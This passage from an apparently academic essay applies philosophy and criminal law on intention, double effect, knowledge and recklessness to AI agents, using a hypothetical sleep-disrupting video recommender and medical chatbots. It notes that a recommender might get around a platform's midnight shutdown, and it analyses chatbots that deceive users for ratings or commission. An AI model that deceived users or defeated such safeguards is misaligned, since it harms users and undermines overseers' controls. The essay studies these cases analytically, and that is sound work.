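This measure also makes it harder to escape blame by failing to predict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the calculation to use the probabilities the agent ought to have had. In one of their examples, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for patients with a heart condition. He honestly believes the drug is safe, but they assess him by what he would have believed if he had read the warning. One could assess a learner that makes no predictions the same way.

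Critics still have some reason to object. Ward and colleagues introduce intention as a concept that underlies blame and legal responsibility, so readers can reasonably connect them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect a full judgement of moral responsibility to combine causation, blameworthiness and intention, but they give no formula for combining them. If an agent is fully blameworthy for a harm it did not intend, their account does not determine how morally responsible it is overall. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who judges moral responsibility by the test for intention alone, but it does not show that the test is wrong about intention.

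### What a blocked agent does next

Counting every foreseen harm as intended would avoid the objection, but it would also discard useful information about how the agent will behave. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains why in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he describes intentions by their roles in a person's planning. Someone in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow has to work out how to get there. His intention also rules out conflicting plans, so in Ashton's illustration he cannot also intend to fly to Shenzhen tomorrow. Finally, it guides his actions, so he watches the departure board and looks for another flight if the airline cancels his.

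Bratman applies this account to a case of two bombers, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes at length. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the enemy's population and weaken its war effort. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows the bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside, and after worrying about this a great deal, he has concluded that the military gain outweighs their deaths. Both bombers expect to kill the children and to weaken the enemy by the same amount.

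The difference appears in the rest of their planning. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, perhaps by finding out when the school is full. He will not order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. If the children move to another building, he changes his target. Strategic Bomber has no such problem to solve and no reason to avoid an evacuation, since he will bomb the plant whether or not the children leave.

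Strategic Bomber closely resembles the recommender with the penalty, since he counted the deaths against the bombing and still went ahead. His case raises what Bratman calls the problem of the package deal. If Strategic Bomber considered the bombing with all its important effects and decided in favour, he seems to have decided on the whole package, including the deaths. People normally intend what they decide to do, so he seems to intend the deaths as well.

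Bratman replies that a person can choose a course of action with a known cost without becoming committed to bringing that cost about. The recommender fits this description. With a penalty of 1 for lost sleep, it scores 2 when the viewer watches for three hours and loses sleep. It would score 3 if he watched for three hours without losing sleep, so it has no reason to make sure that he stays tired.

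This difference helps engineers choose a remedy. The recommender intends the habit, so if the platform removes its most addictive videos, engineers should expect the recommender to look for another way to create it, perhaps by favouring series that end every episode on a cliffhanger. But if the viewer moves his three hours to the afternoon and sleeps well, the recommender would not try to move the viewing back to the night, as a system that intended to keep him awake would. Separating the harm from the viewing is therefore likely to be a lasting remedy.

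The prediction holds only if the remedy does not reduce the agent's reward. If it does, the agent may defeat a safeguard against a harm it does not intend. For example, if the platform shuts the app at midnight, it reduces viewing as well as sleep loss. A capable recommender would then have an incentive to get around the shutdown and recover the lost hours, which would bring back the sleep loss.

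Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, objects that the story of the two bombers leaves open whether their worlds are otherwise identical and what else is going on in their minds. Readers may judge Terror Bomber more harshly because they imagine him as more callous, not because of what he intends. This is mainly a problem for people who use the story to draw a moral conclusion. The prediction about behaviour is easier to isolate, because a formal model can hold everything fixed except the agent's utility. If one recommender were rewarded for hours watched and another for hours of sleep lost, they would show the same content to the same viewers until someone found a way for people to watch without losing sleep.

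### Deception and manipulation

The exclusion of side effects carries over to other concepts that depend on intention. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that deception involves an intention to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Ward and colleagues published a formal definition in 2023, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts for algorithms. Under this definition, a system deceives a person about a claim if it intentionally causes a decision the person makes, the person believes the claim, the claim is false, and the system does not treat it as true. A system can also deceive by leaving something out, without saying anything false.

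*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, sets intention aside. Its definition covers any behaviour that gives someone a false belief and leads them to act in a way that benefits the system. A simpler definition, based purely on effects, would cover anything a system does that causes a false belief. Three imaginary chatbots that answer questions about medicines show how the definitions differ:

- The first earns points when users rate its answers highly. It gives confident answers that it treats as probably false, because confidence earns better ratings.
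- The second earns points for short answers. It leaves out a warning about alcohol to save words, and users conclude that they can safely drink.
- The third earns a commission on sales. It repeats an error from a manufacturer's leaflet, which it treats as true, and customers buy the product.

| Chatbot | Ward's 2023 definition | *AI Deception* | Effects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers for ratings | Deception | Deception | Deception |
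| Missing warning | Not deception | Not deception | Deception |
| Honest error that earns commission | Not deception | Deception | Deception |

Critics worry about cases like the missing warning. The chatbot might predict that every user will misunderstand, but it does not intend to influence them, because their beliefs and actions don't affect its score. A definition that drops intention but still requires the agent to benefit from the mistake also excludes the case, because the chatbot gains only from the short answer. A definition based on effects alone includes the case, but it also includes the honest error and every careful weather forecast that turns out to be wrong.

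Carroll and colleagues find a similar trade-off with manipulation, which they analyse in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose a system that is still learning tries actions at random, and one of them covertly harms a user in a way that would raise its reward. Even a definition that required incentives, covertness and harm would count this as manipulation if it did not also require intent, although the system did it by accident and may never do it again. A still broader definition, which treats any significant change in a person's preferences as manipulation, would include many changes that are good for the person.

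Requiring intent creates its own problem, because researchers do not agree on how to measure it or how much of it manipulation requires. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They use this to separate incidental behaviour, such as a random action, from a systematic pattern that serves an outcome. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) relies on the same contrast to interpret the Act's reference to techniques used "purposefully". The sleep loss the recommender causes fits neither description. It happens every time, so it is not random, but it serves no outcome that the recommender pursues.

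Researchers can avoid the problem in experiments by building the intention into the system. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, and measures it by how far the user's beliefs shift. This measures only effects, but the researchers know what the system was steering towards because they designed it to manipulate. In a commercial product, the same shift in belief might come from steering, an unintentional error or a missing warning.

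Carroll and colleagues mention a possible middle course from the philosopher Baron. She holds that a human manipulator must intend to achieve some aim but need only be reckless about how he achieves it. If that standard can apply to machines, it could cover the chatbot that omits the warning but not the one that repeats an honest error. Applying it would require showing that the first chatbot recognised the risk to its users and went ahead anyway.

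## Does morality excuse harms that were only foreseen?

The objection to the formal definitions assumes that an agent who did not intend a harm is not to blame for it. The most likely support for this assumption is the doctrine of double effect, a moral principle that sometimes permits causing a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally as a means to the same good.

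The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who was writing about self-defence. Aquinas argued that a person may lawfully kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life. But he added that using more violence than necessary is unlawful even when the intention is good, so the doctrine condemned some people for deaths they had not intended from the start.

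### The four conditions

Later Catholic writers turned the idea into a list. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if he meets four conditions:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. He intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not his means of producing the good one.
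4. He has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Suppose a pilot bombs a munitions factory in a just war, knowing that the explosion will kill people who live next door. Attacking the factory is a legitimate act of war, he aims only to destroy it, and the deaths don't help him destroy it. All of this is true whether the bombs kill two people or two thousand. Only the requirement of a proportionately serious reason distinguishes the two raids, and it may forbid the one that kills two thousand.

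The same requirement explains a standard medical example. Many people think a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve his pain, even if she foresees that it will hasten his death. (Specialists in palliative care consider it a myth that properly prescribed opioids hasten death, so the example is largely hypothetical.) No one thinks she may give a lethal dose to a patient with kidney stones. In both cases she intends to relieve pain and merely foresees the death, but the cases differ because the patient with kidney stones would have recovered.

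Even the doctrine's firmest defenders accept that it does not excuse every foreseen harm. Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher who thought the distinction indispensable to ethics, made this point in a 1939 pamphlet she wrote as an undergraduate. Cavanaugh (2015), in *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*, quotes her as holding that no action is excusable if its consequences involve a greater evil than the good of the action itself, whether or not those consequences are accidental.

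### Taking a risk to spare others

Walzer (1977) argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that the four conditions still permit too much. His main example comes from the memoir of Frank Richards, a First World War soldier who had to clear cellars in a French village. The safest method was to throw a bomb into each cellar and then look inside. Because civilians were hiding in some of them, Richards and a comrade shouted first. At one cellar they shouted twice, heard nothing and were about to pull the pins when a young woman called out. She and her family had been too frightened to answer.

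If Richards had thrown his bombs without shouting, he would still have met all four conditions. The cellars were legitimate targets because enemy soldiers were using many of them. Killing the family would have served none of his aims. Over many cellars, the military gain might well have outweighed the civilian deaths. Yet Richards believed that killing the family without a warning would have been murder, and Walzer agrees that he was right to shout.

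Walzer therefore adds that an agent who aims only at the good effect must also try to reduce the harm he foresees, "accepting costs to himself". Shouting was dangerous, because any German soldiers in the cellar could have come out firing. Walzer also discusses a British journalist's account of the Korean War, without vouching for its fairness. When American troops came under fire from a hillside, they called in tanks, artillery and aircraft. This method was meant to save soldiers' lives, but the journalist was certain only that it killed many civilians. This time the bombardment missed the enemy machine gunners, and a platoon had to work its way along the hill anyway. Walzer thinks the troops should have sent a patrol around the enemy position first, even if bombardment would have satisfied the proportionality rule.

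He says that how much risk soldiers must accept depends on the target, the urgency and the available technology, so he rejects any fixed threshold, such as permitting a one-in-ten chance of killing a civilian but not a three-in-ten chance. He argues instead that civilians have a right to "due care", and compares this to the right of people in a street where a gas company is working on the pipes. The workmen must normally follow strict safety rules, but they may relax them if a neighbouring street is about to explode.

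Due care and proportionality are separate requirements. A raid may kill too many people for the value of its target even if the pilots take every precaution. Conversely, suppose a raid kills ten people and its target is important enough to justify ten deaths. The raid was still wrong if a warning would have saved eight of the people at little risk to the pilots. Saying that they did not intend the deaths does not help the pilots in either case. Walzer calls merely not intending such deaths "too easy", since soldiers in battle are usually thinking about the enemy anyway.

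### Sidgwick's wider definition

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick recommends that, in exact moral or legal discussion, we count as intended every consequence a person foresees as certain or probable. He argues that we are responsible for a bad consequence we foresaw, even if we did not want it for itself or as a means to something else, because we chose it by acting anyway.

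Sidgwick still thinks it matters what the person wanted, but he treats this as motive rather than intention. A man who lies under oath to save his father has a good motive and a wrong intention. By the same reasoning, the owner who blows up his aircraft for the insurance money intends to kill the passengers. He can say only that killing them was not his motive.

Sidgwick is right that lack of desire is no defence, but his definition does not follow from this. The owner can be responsible for the deaths without having intended them. The definition also gives strange results when a harm is only probable. Suppose a surgeon performs an operation that is her patient's only chance of survival, knowing that it will probably kill him. On Sidgwick's definition, she intends his death. But her purpose is to keep him alive, and if he dies the operation has failed. Duff uses the same case to argue that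 she does not even kill him intentionally. Sidgwick could reply that she is not to blame, since the operation was worth the risk. In that case, her justification clears her, and calling the death intended only suggests, wrongly, that she murdered him.

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Anscombe blamed Sidgwick's refusal to distinguish intended from foreseen consequences for English moral philosophy's turn to consequentialism, a word she coined there for theories that allow any action if the results are good enough. She believed that some actions, such as murdering an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences, and that we cannot maintain such prohibitions without the distinction.

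Cavanaugh explains why with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim, a traveller, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim were as responsible for what he foresees as for what he aims at, refusing would also make him a murderer. He would break an absolute rule against murder whatever he did, and could only compare the number of deaths. Anscombe answers that Jim does not murder the villagers by refusing. Their deaths are neither his aim nor his means, and he could have prevented them only by committing murder.

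Someone who thinks Jim should shoot one villager to save nineteen has no reason to accept this argument. Even for those who accept absolute prohibitions, the argument excuses only a person whose sole alternative was absolutely forbidden. It does not excuse the aircraft owner, who could have avoided killing his passengers by leaving the bomb at home.

### Whether an action is wrong, and what is wrong with the agent

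Other philosophers deny that intention affects whether an action is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She argues that it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend. He needs to know how important the factory is and what the bombs will do to the hospital.

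A defender of double effect can reply that intentions also affect what the pilot does. As in Bratman's example of the two bombers, a pilot who wants the children dead will look for them elsewhere if the hospital moves. But Thomson can accept this and condemn the later attack on its own facts. She need not condemn the raid on the factory if another pilot could have justified dropping the same bombs at the same moment. Her argument is strongest when the two pilots act identically, and less decisive when a bad intention shapes how someone carries out the action.

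T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), agrees that intention does not usually make an otherwise permissible action wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he thinks a bad intention can still explain what is morally faulty about the agent's reasoning. Suppose the raid on the factory is justified and two pilots could carry it out. One wants to destroy the factory, and the other wants to kill the children and uses the factory as a pretext. Either is permitted to drop the bombs, but the second deserves criticism because he treated the children's deaths as a reason for the raid.

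This makes intention relevant to blame, but it does not support the objection's assumption, because a bad intention is only one way of reasoning badly. A third pilot might bomb a worthless target beside the hospital because he wants to finish his shift early. He does not intend to kill the children, but the raid is wrong, and Scanlon's view does not clear him of blame, because he reasoned badly in giving their lives almost no weight.

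Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre object that the doctrine's requirement of a proportionately serious reason is too vague to justify anything by itself. They argue that the justification for a particular harm comes from a further explanation of why it is permissible, which often has little to do with double effect. The Stanford entry raises a similar problem for self-driving cars. Suppose a designer programs a car to swerve onto the pavement to avoid a crash with more victims. A pedestrian's death would be a side effect, as it is when someone diverts the trolley in the trolley problem. But the designer would still have to ask what passengers and pedestrians are owed, and whether drivers have accepted a risk that pedestrians have not.

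### Credit and blame

Duff accepts the distinction between intended and foreseen effects but argues that people must also answer for a side effect they foresaw if it was a reason not to act.

For Duff, people deserve praise for a good effect only if they directly intended it, but they can be blamed for a harm they only foresaw. In one of his examples, someone opens a factory in an area of high unemployment because labour there is cheap. She knows that it will help the unemployed, but she deserves no credit for this because it is no part of her reason. If she also knew that the factory would poison the local river, she could not escape responsibility by saying that the poisoning was no part of her reason either.

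Duff allows that people can sometimes disclaim responsibility for a harm they foresaw. Suppose an examiner fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will end the student's career. He might say that academic standards justify ruining her career, or that her career was not his concern because an examiner's job is only to judge the thesis. Duff suggests that a doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a girl under the age of consent may also be responsible only for her patient's health, even though she foresees that the prescription will make an offence easier. But a gunsmith who sells a gun to someone he knows will use it in a crime cannot disclaim responsibility in this way.

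The gunsmith must answer for the harm and the doctor perhaps need not, because their roles require them to consider different things. Intention cannot explain the difference, since none of these people intends the harm. Nor can they settle the matter by declaring that the harm is not their concern. Although whether someone intends an effect depends on her own reasons, whether she must answer for a side effect depends on what she ought to have taken into account, and other people can dispute that.

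Duff still thinks that intending a harm is a distinctive wrong, because someone who sets out to kill another person attacks him, and the victim suffers the attack as well as the death. Even so, he would convict of murder both someone who intends to kill and someone who is certain that his action will kill. But when someone causes a serious injury without expecting it to be fatal, and the victim dies, Duff argues that it should be murder only if he directly intended the injury, not if he merely foresaw it.

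### The problem of closeness

All of these views except Sidgwick's need a way to tell a means from a side effect. Philippa Foot showed how hard this can be in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In her example, a fat man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, trapping a party of cavers inside. Flood water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to blow him up and say that they intended only to clear the exit and merely foresaw his death. His death is too close to what they intend for them to separate the two, but "close" is hard to define.

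The problem extends to the doctrine's standard example of wrongdoing. Bennett (1980) points out that a terror bomber strictly needs only for the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians he bombs are dead. His plan would still have succeeded if they all came back to life after the war. The deaths are a side effect even of terror bombing when the plan is described this finely. The looping trolley track raised the same difficulty for the formal definitions, since the verdict depended on whether the diagram treated hitting the man and killing him as one variable or two.

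Duff tries several answers. One is that a person who intends an effect also intends whatever it logically entails. This works for a man who hides a corpse, since he cannot succeed without preventing its burial. It also lets a drinker say he does not intend his hangover, because drinking whisky causes a hangover but does not entail one. But Duff imagines someone who beheads a person to test a new guillotine and claims not to intend the death. It seems obvious that he intends to kill, even though it is debatable whether beheading logically entails death, so whether he intends the death cannot depend on logical entailment.

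Duff then suggests that some harms are part of the intended result. Destroying an aircraft in flight includes destroying what is inside it, so perhaps the owner does intend to kill his passengers. Likewise, an air force that flattens a whole town to destroy one factory intends to kill the inhabitants, whereas a pilot who aims at the factory does not, even if he is sure that some bombs will miss. This verdict on the aircraft owner is more natural, but it conflicts with Duff's own test of failure, because the owner's plan would succeed even if every passenger survived.

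His third proposal counts a harm as intended if nothing could possibly prevent it once the intended result occurs. A driver who tries to knock a policeman off his car by steering into oncoming traffic intends to injure him seriously, since he cannot do one without the other. Much then depends on what counts as possible. Duff admits he is uncertain and concludes that the boundary may be unavoidably vague.

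Duff also thinks that deciding what someone intended sometimes depends on values. In one English case, a man obstructed an arrest because he believed the officer had the wrong person, and claimed that he was trying to help the police. The court convicted him of obstructing the officer. Duff thinks the judges were really deciding that the officer, not a bystander, should determine what the officer's duty was. But if people decide what someone intended by first deciding what he should have done, they cannot then use his intention as independent evidence that he did wrong. Psychologists have found that values similarly influence ordinary judgements about side effects.

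Warren Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something because their involvement served his purpose, and whether this harmed them. This avoids the question of whether he intended the death itself. The cavers do this to the man in the exit, and the terror bomber does it to the civilians, so describing their intentions more narrowly doesn't help them. The pilot who bombs the factory doesn't involve the neighbours in this way, because their presence is no use to him.

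The drawback is that Quinn's category also includes actions that many people admire or accept. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade, for example, uses his own body to protect his comrades. Defenders of double effect traditionally say that he only foresees his death. But as Shelly Kagan observes, if someone else pushed the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm. Quinn can allow such actions, because he holds only that harming people in this way needs a stronger justification than harming them as a side effect. Those who accept his view must then explain in another way why the soldier acts permissibly. Quinn, too, holds that a harmful side effect needs a justification.

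The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged. This is a problem for double effect, but a worse one for the objection's assumption that no one is to blame for unintended harm. If almost any harm counts as unintended when described finely enough, that assumption makes the cavers and the man with the guillotine blameless. Either the description is too fine or the assumption is false, so anyone who keeps the narrow definition of intention has to give up the assumption.

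### From "not intended" to "not to blame"

Anscombe's view comes closest of these to supporting the step from "not intended" to "not to blame". In *Modern Moral Philosophy* she argues that a person is responsible for the bad consequences of his bad actions but not for those of his good ones. He therefore escapes blame for a bad consequence only if his action was good, and the absence of a bad intention does not make an action good. The aircraft owner acted wrongly in destroying an aircraft to defraud his insurer, so on her view he is also responsible for the deaths.

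The other views also do not excuse a harm just because it was foreseen but not intended. Double effect requires a proportionate reason, and Walzer also requires precautions. Sidgwick would say that the owner did intend the deaths. Thomson and Scanlon would judge the bombing by the reasons for and against it, and Duff would require the owner to justify it.

A narrower inference is still possible. Someone who has shown that his action was justified and that he took due care can still be blamed if he acted in order to cause the harm, like the pilot who uses the factory as a pretext. Showing that he did not intend the harm removes that ground for blame. A test for intention can show this, but it cannot show that the action was justified or that he took due care.

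## Can knowledge or recklessness take the place of intention?

In criminal law, showing that a harm was only a side effect is rarely a complete defence. A defendant can be guilty of many offences if he knew the harm would follow or consciously took an unreasonable risk of causing it. Ashton suggests judging an algorithm's side effects in the same way, by asking whether the agent foresaw them and, if not, whether a reasonable person would have. If these standards work for AI agents, researchers can keep the narrow definition of intention and use a different test for side effects.

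### Virtual, practical and substantial certainty

Knowledge is the nearest substitute for intention. English law takes its test from the House of Lords' *R v. Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted to injure the child seriously. The trial judge told the jurors they could still find that he intended serious injury if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it, and they convicted him of murder.

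The House of Lords, then England's highest court, replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main opinion, said that the phrase "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and therefore between murder and manslaughter. He approved a stricter direction to juries. If a defendant did not aim to cause death or serious injury, jurors may find that he intended it only if they are sure that his actions were virtually certain to cause it, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he realized this.

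Judges had tried lower thresholds before. In *Hyam*, a woman burned down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but each used a different test. One required that she foresaw death or serious injury as highly probable, another that she foresaw it as probable, and the third only that she realised there was a serious risk.

Lord Steyn accepted that the higher threshold has a drawback. A terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb-disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, so he may be guilty only of manslaughter, although a judge can still sentence him to life.

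According to Lord Steyn, a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result under the rule. Yet the jury direction only sets out when jurors *may* find intention. The legal commentary *Woollin: more on foresight and all that* discusses a similar uncertainty in an earlier case, *Moloney*. That case could be read as treating foresight as no more than evidence of intention, but Lord Bridge, who gave the main opinion, made an exception for results foreseen as morally certain. His example was a man who boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. The man intends to go there, even if he is only trying to escape his pursuers and Manchester is the last place he wants to be. Courts can leave this question partly to the jury, but anyone who writes a formal definition has to decide whether foresight counts as intention or is only evidence of it.

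The *Model Penal Code* avoids the problem by treating knowledge as a separate level of fault. A person acts knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause the result. According to OpenCasebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code recommends that legislatures use its four levels of fault instead of older terms, such as "maliciously", that had no fixed meaning.

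The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* illustrates knowledge with the example of a children's rights campaigner who blows up a factory because it relies on child labour. She would prefer not to hurt the night guard, but she is practically certain that the explosion will kill him. She therefore kills him knowingly, and the prosecutor need not argue that she intended his death. The Model Penal Code treats both knowing and purposeful killings as murder.

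American tort law, which governs claims for compensation, uses "intention" in the broader sense. A person intends a result if he acts in order to cause it or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he could be liable for battery even if he meant no harm, as long as he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

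### A definition with two clauses

Ashton turned the legal idea into a formal definition. Suppose an agent takes an action *a* in order to bring about a result *Y*. *X* is a separate outcome, and *C* is a threshold below 1, such as 0.99, that represents virtual certainty. The agent obliquely intends *X* if, on its own estimate, either of these conditions holds:

$$P(X \mid a) > C \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(X \mid a, Y) > C$$

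The first condition is that *X* is almost certain if the agent takes the action. The second is that *X* is almost certain if the agent takes the action and gets the result it wants.

Neither condition refers to the agent's utility. The habit-forming recommender is certain to make its viewer lose sleep, so it obliquely intends the sleep loss whether its developer sets the penalty at 0, 1 or 1.9. Leaving a harm out of the objective therefore doesn't help a developer under this test. Ashton also points out that a court using the first condition would only have to establish that the agent had a goal, not identify it.

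The second condition covers plans that will probably fail. In Ashton's example, the aircraft owner's bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. If it does explode, the insurer pays and everyone on board dies. The probability of the deaths, given that he plants the bomb, is 0.015, which is far below any reasonable threshold. But the probability of the deaths, given that he plants the bomb and collects the insurance, is

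$$\frac{P(\text{deaths and payment})}{P(\text{payment})} = \frac{0.015}{0.015} = 1$$

He cannot succeed without killing the passengers, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

Ashton took this condition from a draft bill that never became law. Under the bill, a person would intend a side effect if he knew it would occur in the ordinary course of events if he succeeded in his purpose. The argument for the condition is consistency. If the owner had wanted the passengers dead, the poor odds of success would be no defence, just as they are no defence for an assassin who fires from far away. It would be strange if the same odds helped an owner who wanted the insurance money. Yet they do help him under the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge and the *Woollin* direction, because the deaths are not nearly certain to follow from what he does.

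The difference matters most when the bomb fails to explode, as it will 98.5% of the time. No one has died, so the owner cannot be guilty of murder or manslaughter. He can be guilty of attempted murder, but in England that requires an intention to kill, not just recklessness. Ashton concludes that the owner has the necessary oblique intention, because it depends on what he believed when he planted the bomb. Software agents can make thousands of attempts that are each unlikely to succeed, so a test based only on the overall chance of harm could clear them of intending any of it.

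### Harmless and justified side effects

The definition also covers outcomes that no one would call harms. As Ashton notes, the owner who plants the bomb obliquely intends not to go shopping, since he cannot do both. By the second condition, anyone who enters a race to win obliquely intends everyone else to lose, however poor his own chances. These results are odd but harmless, because people don't have to explain a side effect, such as leaving footprints in the snow, unless there was some reason to avoid it.

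Ashton accepts that the dentist's patient obliquely intends his own pain, because pain is a reason to avoid having a tooth out and he is almost certain to feel some. The dentist obliquely intends it too, but she is not to blame, because the patient needs the treatment and has agreed to it. The definition is too broad only if everyone who intends a harm is to blame for it. Assuming that is as mistaken as assuming that nobody is to blame for a harm they didn't intend. Ashton treats justifications, such as necessity, as separate from the theory of intention.

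The criminal lawyer J. C. Smith gives a more difficult example, in which a father throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injuries but the child will otherwise die in the fire. Smith proposes that a person does not obliquely intend a result that he is acting to avoid. Ashton builds a similar exception into the formal definition by requiring *X* and *Y* to concern different variables. If one variable records whether the child lives or dies, and the father acts to save the child's life, he cannot obliquely intend the child's death, even if the fall is almost certain to be fatal.

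The injuries are harder to exclude, because whether the father obliquely intends them depends on how someone has drawn the diagram, as with the looping trolley track. If the diagram has a separate variable for broken bones, he obliquely intends to break the child's bones. In that case, if the child died from the fall, the father would have the state of mind for murder in England, where an intention to cause really serious harm is enough, and he would have to rely on a justification. If a single variable records the child's condition as unhurt, injured or dead, the father does not obliquely intend the injuries either.

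### Implicit aim

Ashton's 2021 definition of *direct* intention has a broader version of this problem. An agent directly intended a result if it had a choice, could observe the result, could foresee causing it and aimed at it. But Ashton lets what he calls implicit aim replace the last condition. An agent has implicit aim if it could have taken another action that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

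Most avoidable side effects meet this condition. Plain content is less likely to keep the viewer awake, so the recommender directly intends the sleep loss. The aircraft owner could have left his bomb at home, so he directly intends the deaths, and oblique intention is no longer needed to cover them. The side effect doesn't have to be likely. Suppose a commuter drives to work when she could take the train. She can foresee that she might cause a crash, and taking the train would make one less likely, so by this definition she directly intends to crash.

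Ashton defends the clause on the grounds that it reflects what courts already do. If someone aims a gun he knows is loaded at another person's head and fires, a court will conclude that he meant to harm the victim. That conclusion is reasonable, but only because it is hard to think of any other reason for firing. The commuter has an obvious other reason for driving, so her choice of the riskier option is poor evidence that she wants to crash. The clause equates an aim with something that is only sometimes good evidence of it.

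Ashton recognises part of the difficulty when he considers using the clause to control an agent. A vehicle that always chose the action least likely to cause harm might never leave the garage. He has since replaced implicit aim with a counterfactual test of whether the agent would have acted differently if its action could not bring about the result. The commuter would still drive if crashes were impossible, so she does not intend to crash.

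### Blame as a number

Another approach measures blame directly, without a threshold for certainty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an action's degree of blameworthiness as the amount by which it raises the probability of a harm compared with an alternative action. They reduce that amount if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent.

Because it compares actions, this measure excludes harm that would have happened anyway. In one of their examples, six people will die if a man does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 20% chance of being killed. If he does nothing, his degree of blame is 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth, assuming that pulling the lever requires no sacrifice from him. Ashton's first condition contains no such comparison. All six deaths are certain if the man does nothing, so all six pass the threshold.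 One has to add, as Ashton does in his verbal definition, that the action must cause the outcome.

The recommender was fully blameworthy for the sleep loss on the assumption that plain content cost no more to show. Suppose we instead accept the company's argument that two lost hours of viewing are a cost. Addictive content raises the probability of sleep loss from 0 to 1, so the increase is 1, and the extra cost of plain content is 2. The degree of blameworthiness is therefore

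$$1 \times \frac{N-2}{N}$$

As long as *N* exceeds the cost of every available action, whoever makes the calculation can choose it.

| *N* | Calculation | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 ÷ 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 ÷ 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 98 ÷ 100 | 0.98 |

The recommender does the same thing to the same viewer in every row. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective and expect *N* to depend on the situation. Some discount seems necessary. In another of their examples, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom is certain to die if Bob does nothing, but people do not usually blame Bob for Tom's death.

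The formula also has no term for the seriousness of the harm. If addictive content killed the viewer instead of keeping him awake, the increase in probability and the extra cost would be the same, so an *N* of 2.5 would still give 0.2. A court could choose an *N* of 1,000 for deaths, which gives 0.998. But to choose that *N*, it would first have to decide how much lost viewing can excuse a death, which is most of the moral question.

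### Recklessness and the outside standard

The law of recklessness makes this judgement explicit. To prove recklessness under the Model Penal Code, the prosecution must show that the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that doing so was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in his situation.

Awareness depends on what the defendant actually thought. In *R v. G* (2003), two English boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the flames to go out on the concrete. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the boys had not realised that the buildings were at risk, even though an adult would have.

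Whether a risk is justified depends on what the person hoped to achieve and what could go wrong. A driver may be justified in speeding to get a dying passenger to hospital, but not in speeding to impress a friend. No single probability of harm can separate justified risks from unjustified ones. As Ashton points out, a risk that might be acceptable if only a window could break may be unacceptable if someone could die. The requirement of gross deviation means that a small error in judging a risk does not make someone a criminal.

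These last two judgements need a standard from outside the agent. With a penalty of 1 for lost sleep, the recommender still scores higher by showing addictive content, so by its own objective the harm is worth causing. Any risk that a utility-maximising agent takes is justified by its own objective in the same way, because it always takes the action with the highest expected score. If the agent's own utility determined whether a risk was justified, the agent could never be reckless, however little weight its objective gave to human life.

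Ashton concludes that preventing recklessness is in many ways harder for a programmer than preventing intentional harm. The programmer needs an external benchmark, which may change, and a ranking of how serious different outcomes are. But recklessness may be easier to establish in court, because it doesn't require proof that the agent believed the harm was almost certain. This leaves open whether an AI system can be aware of a risk in the legal sense.

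### Accepting a possible harm

Many civil-law systems, whose criminal law rests mainly on codes, draw the line between intention and lesser fault in a different place. They recognise a form of intention called *dolus eventualis*. In German law, a person acts with this form of intention if he recognises that a result is possible and accepts it. If he recognises the possibility but seriously trusts that the result will not happen, he is only consciously negligent.

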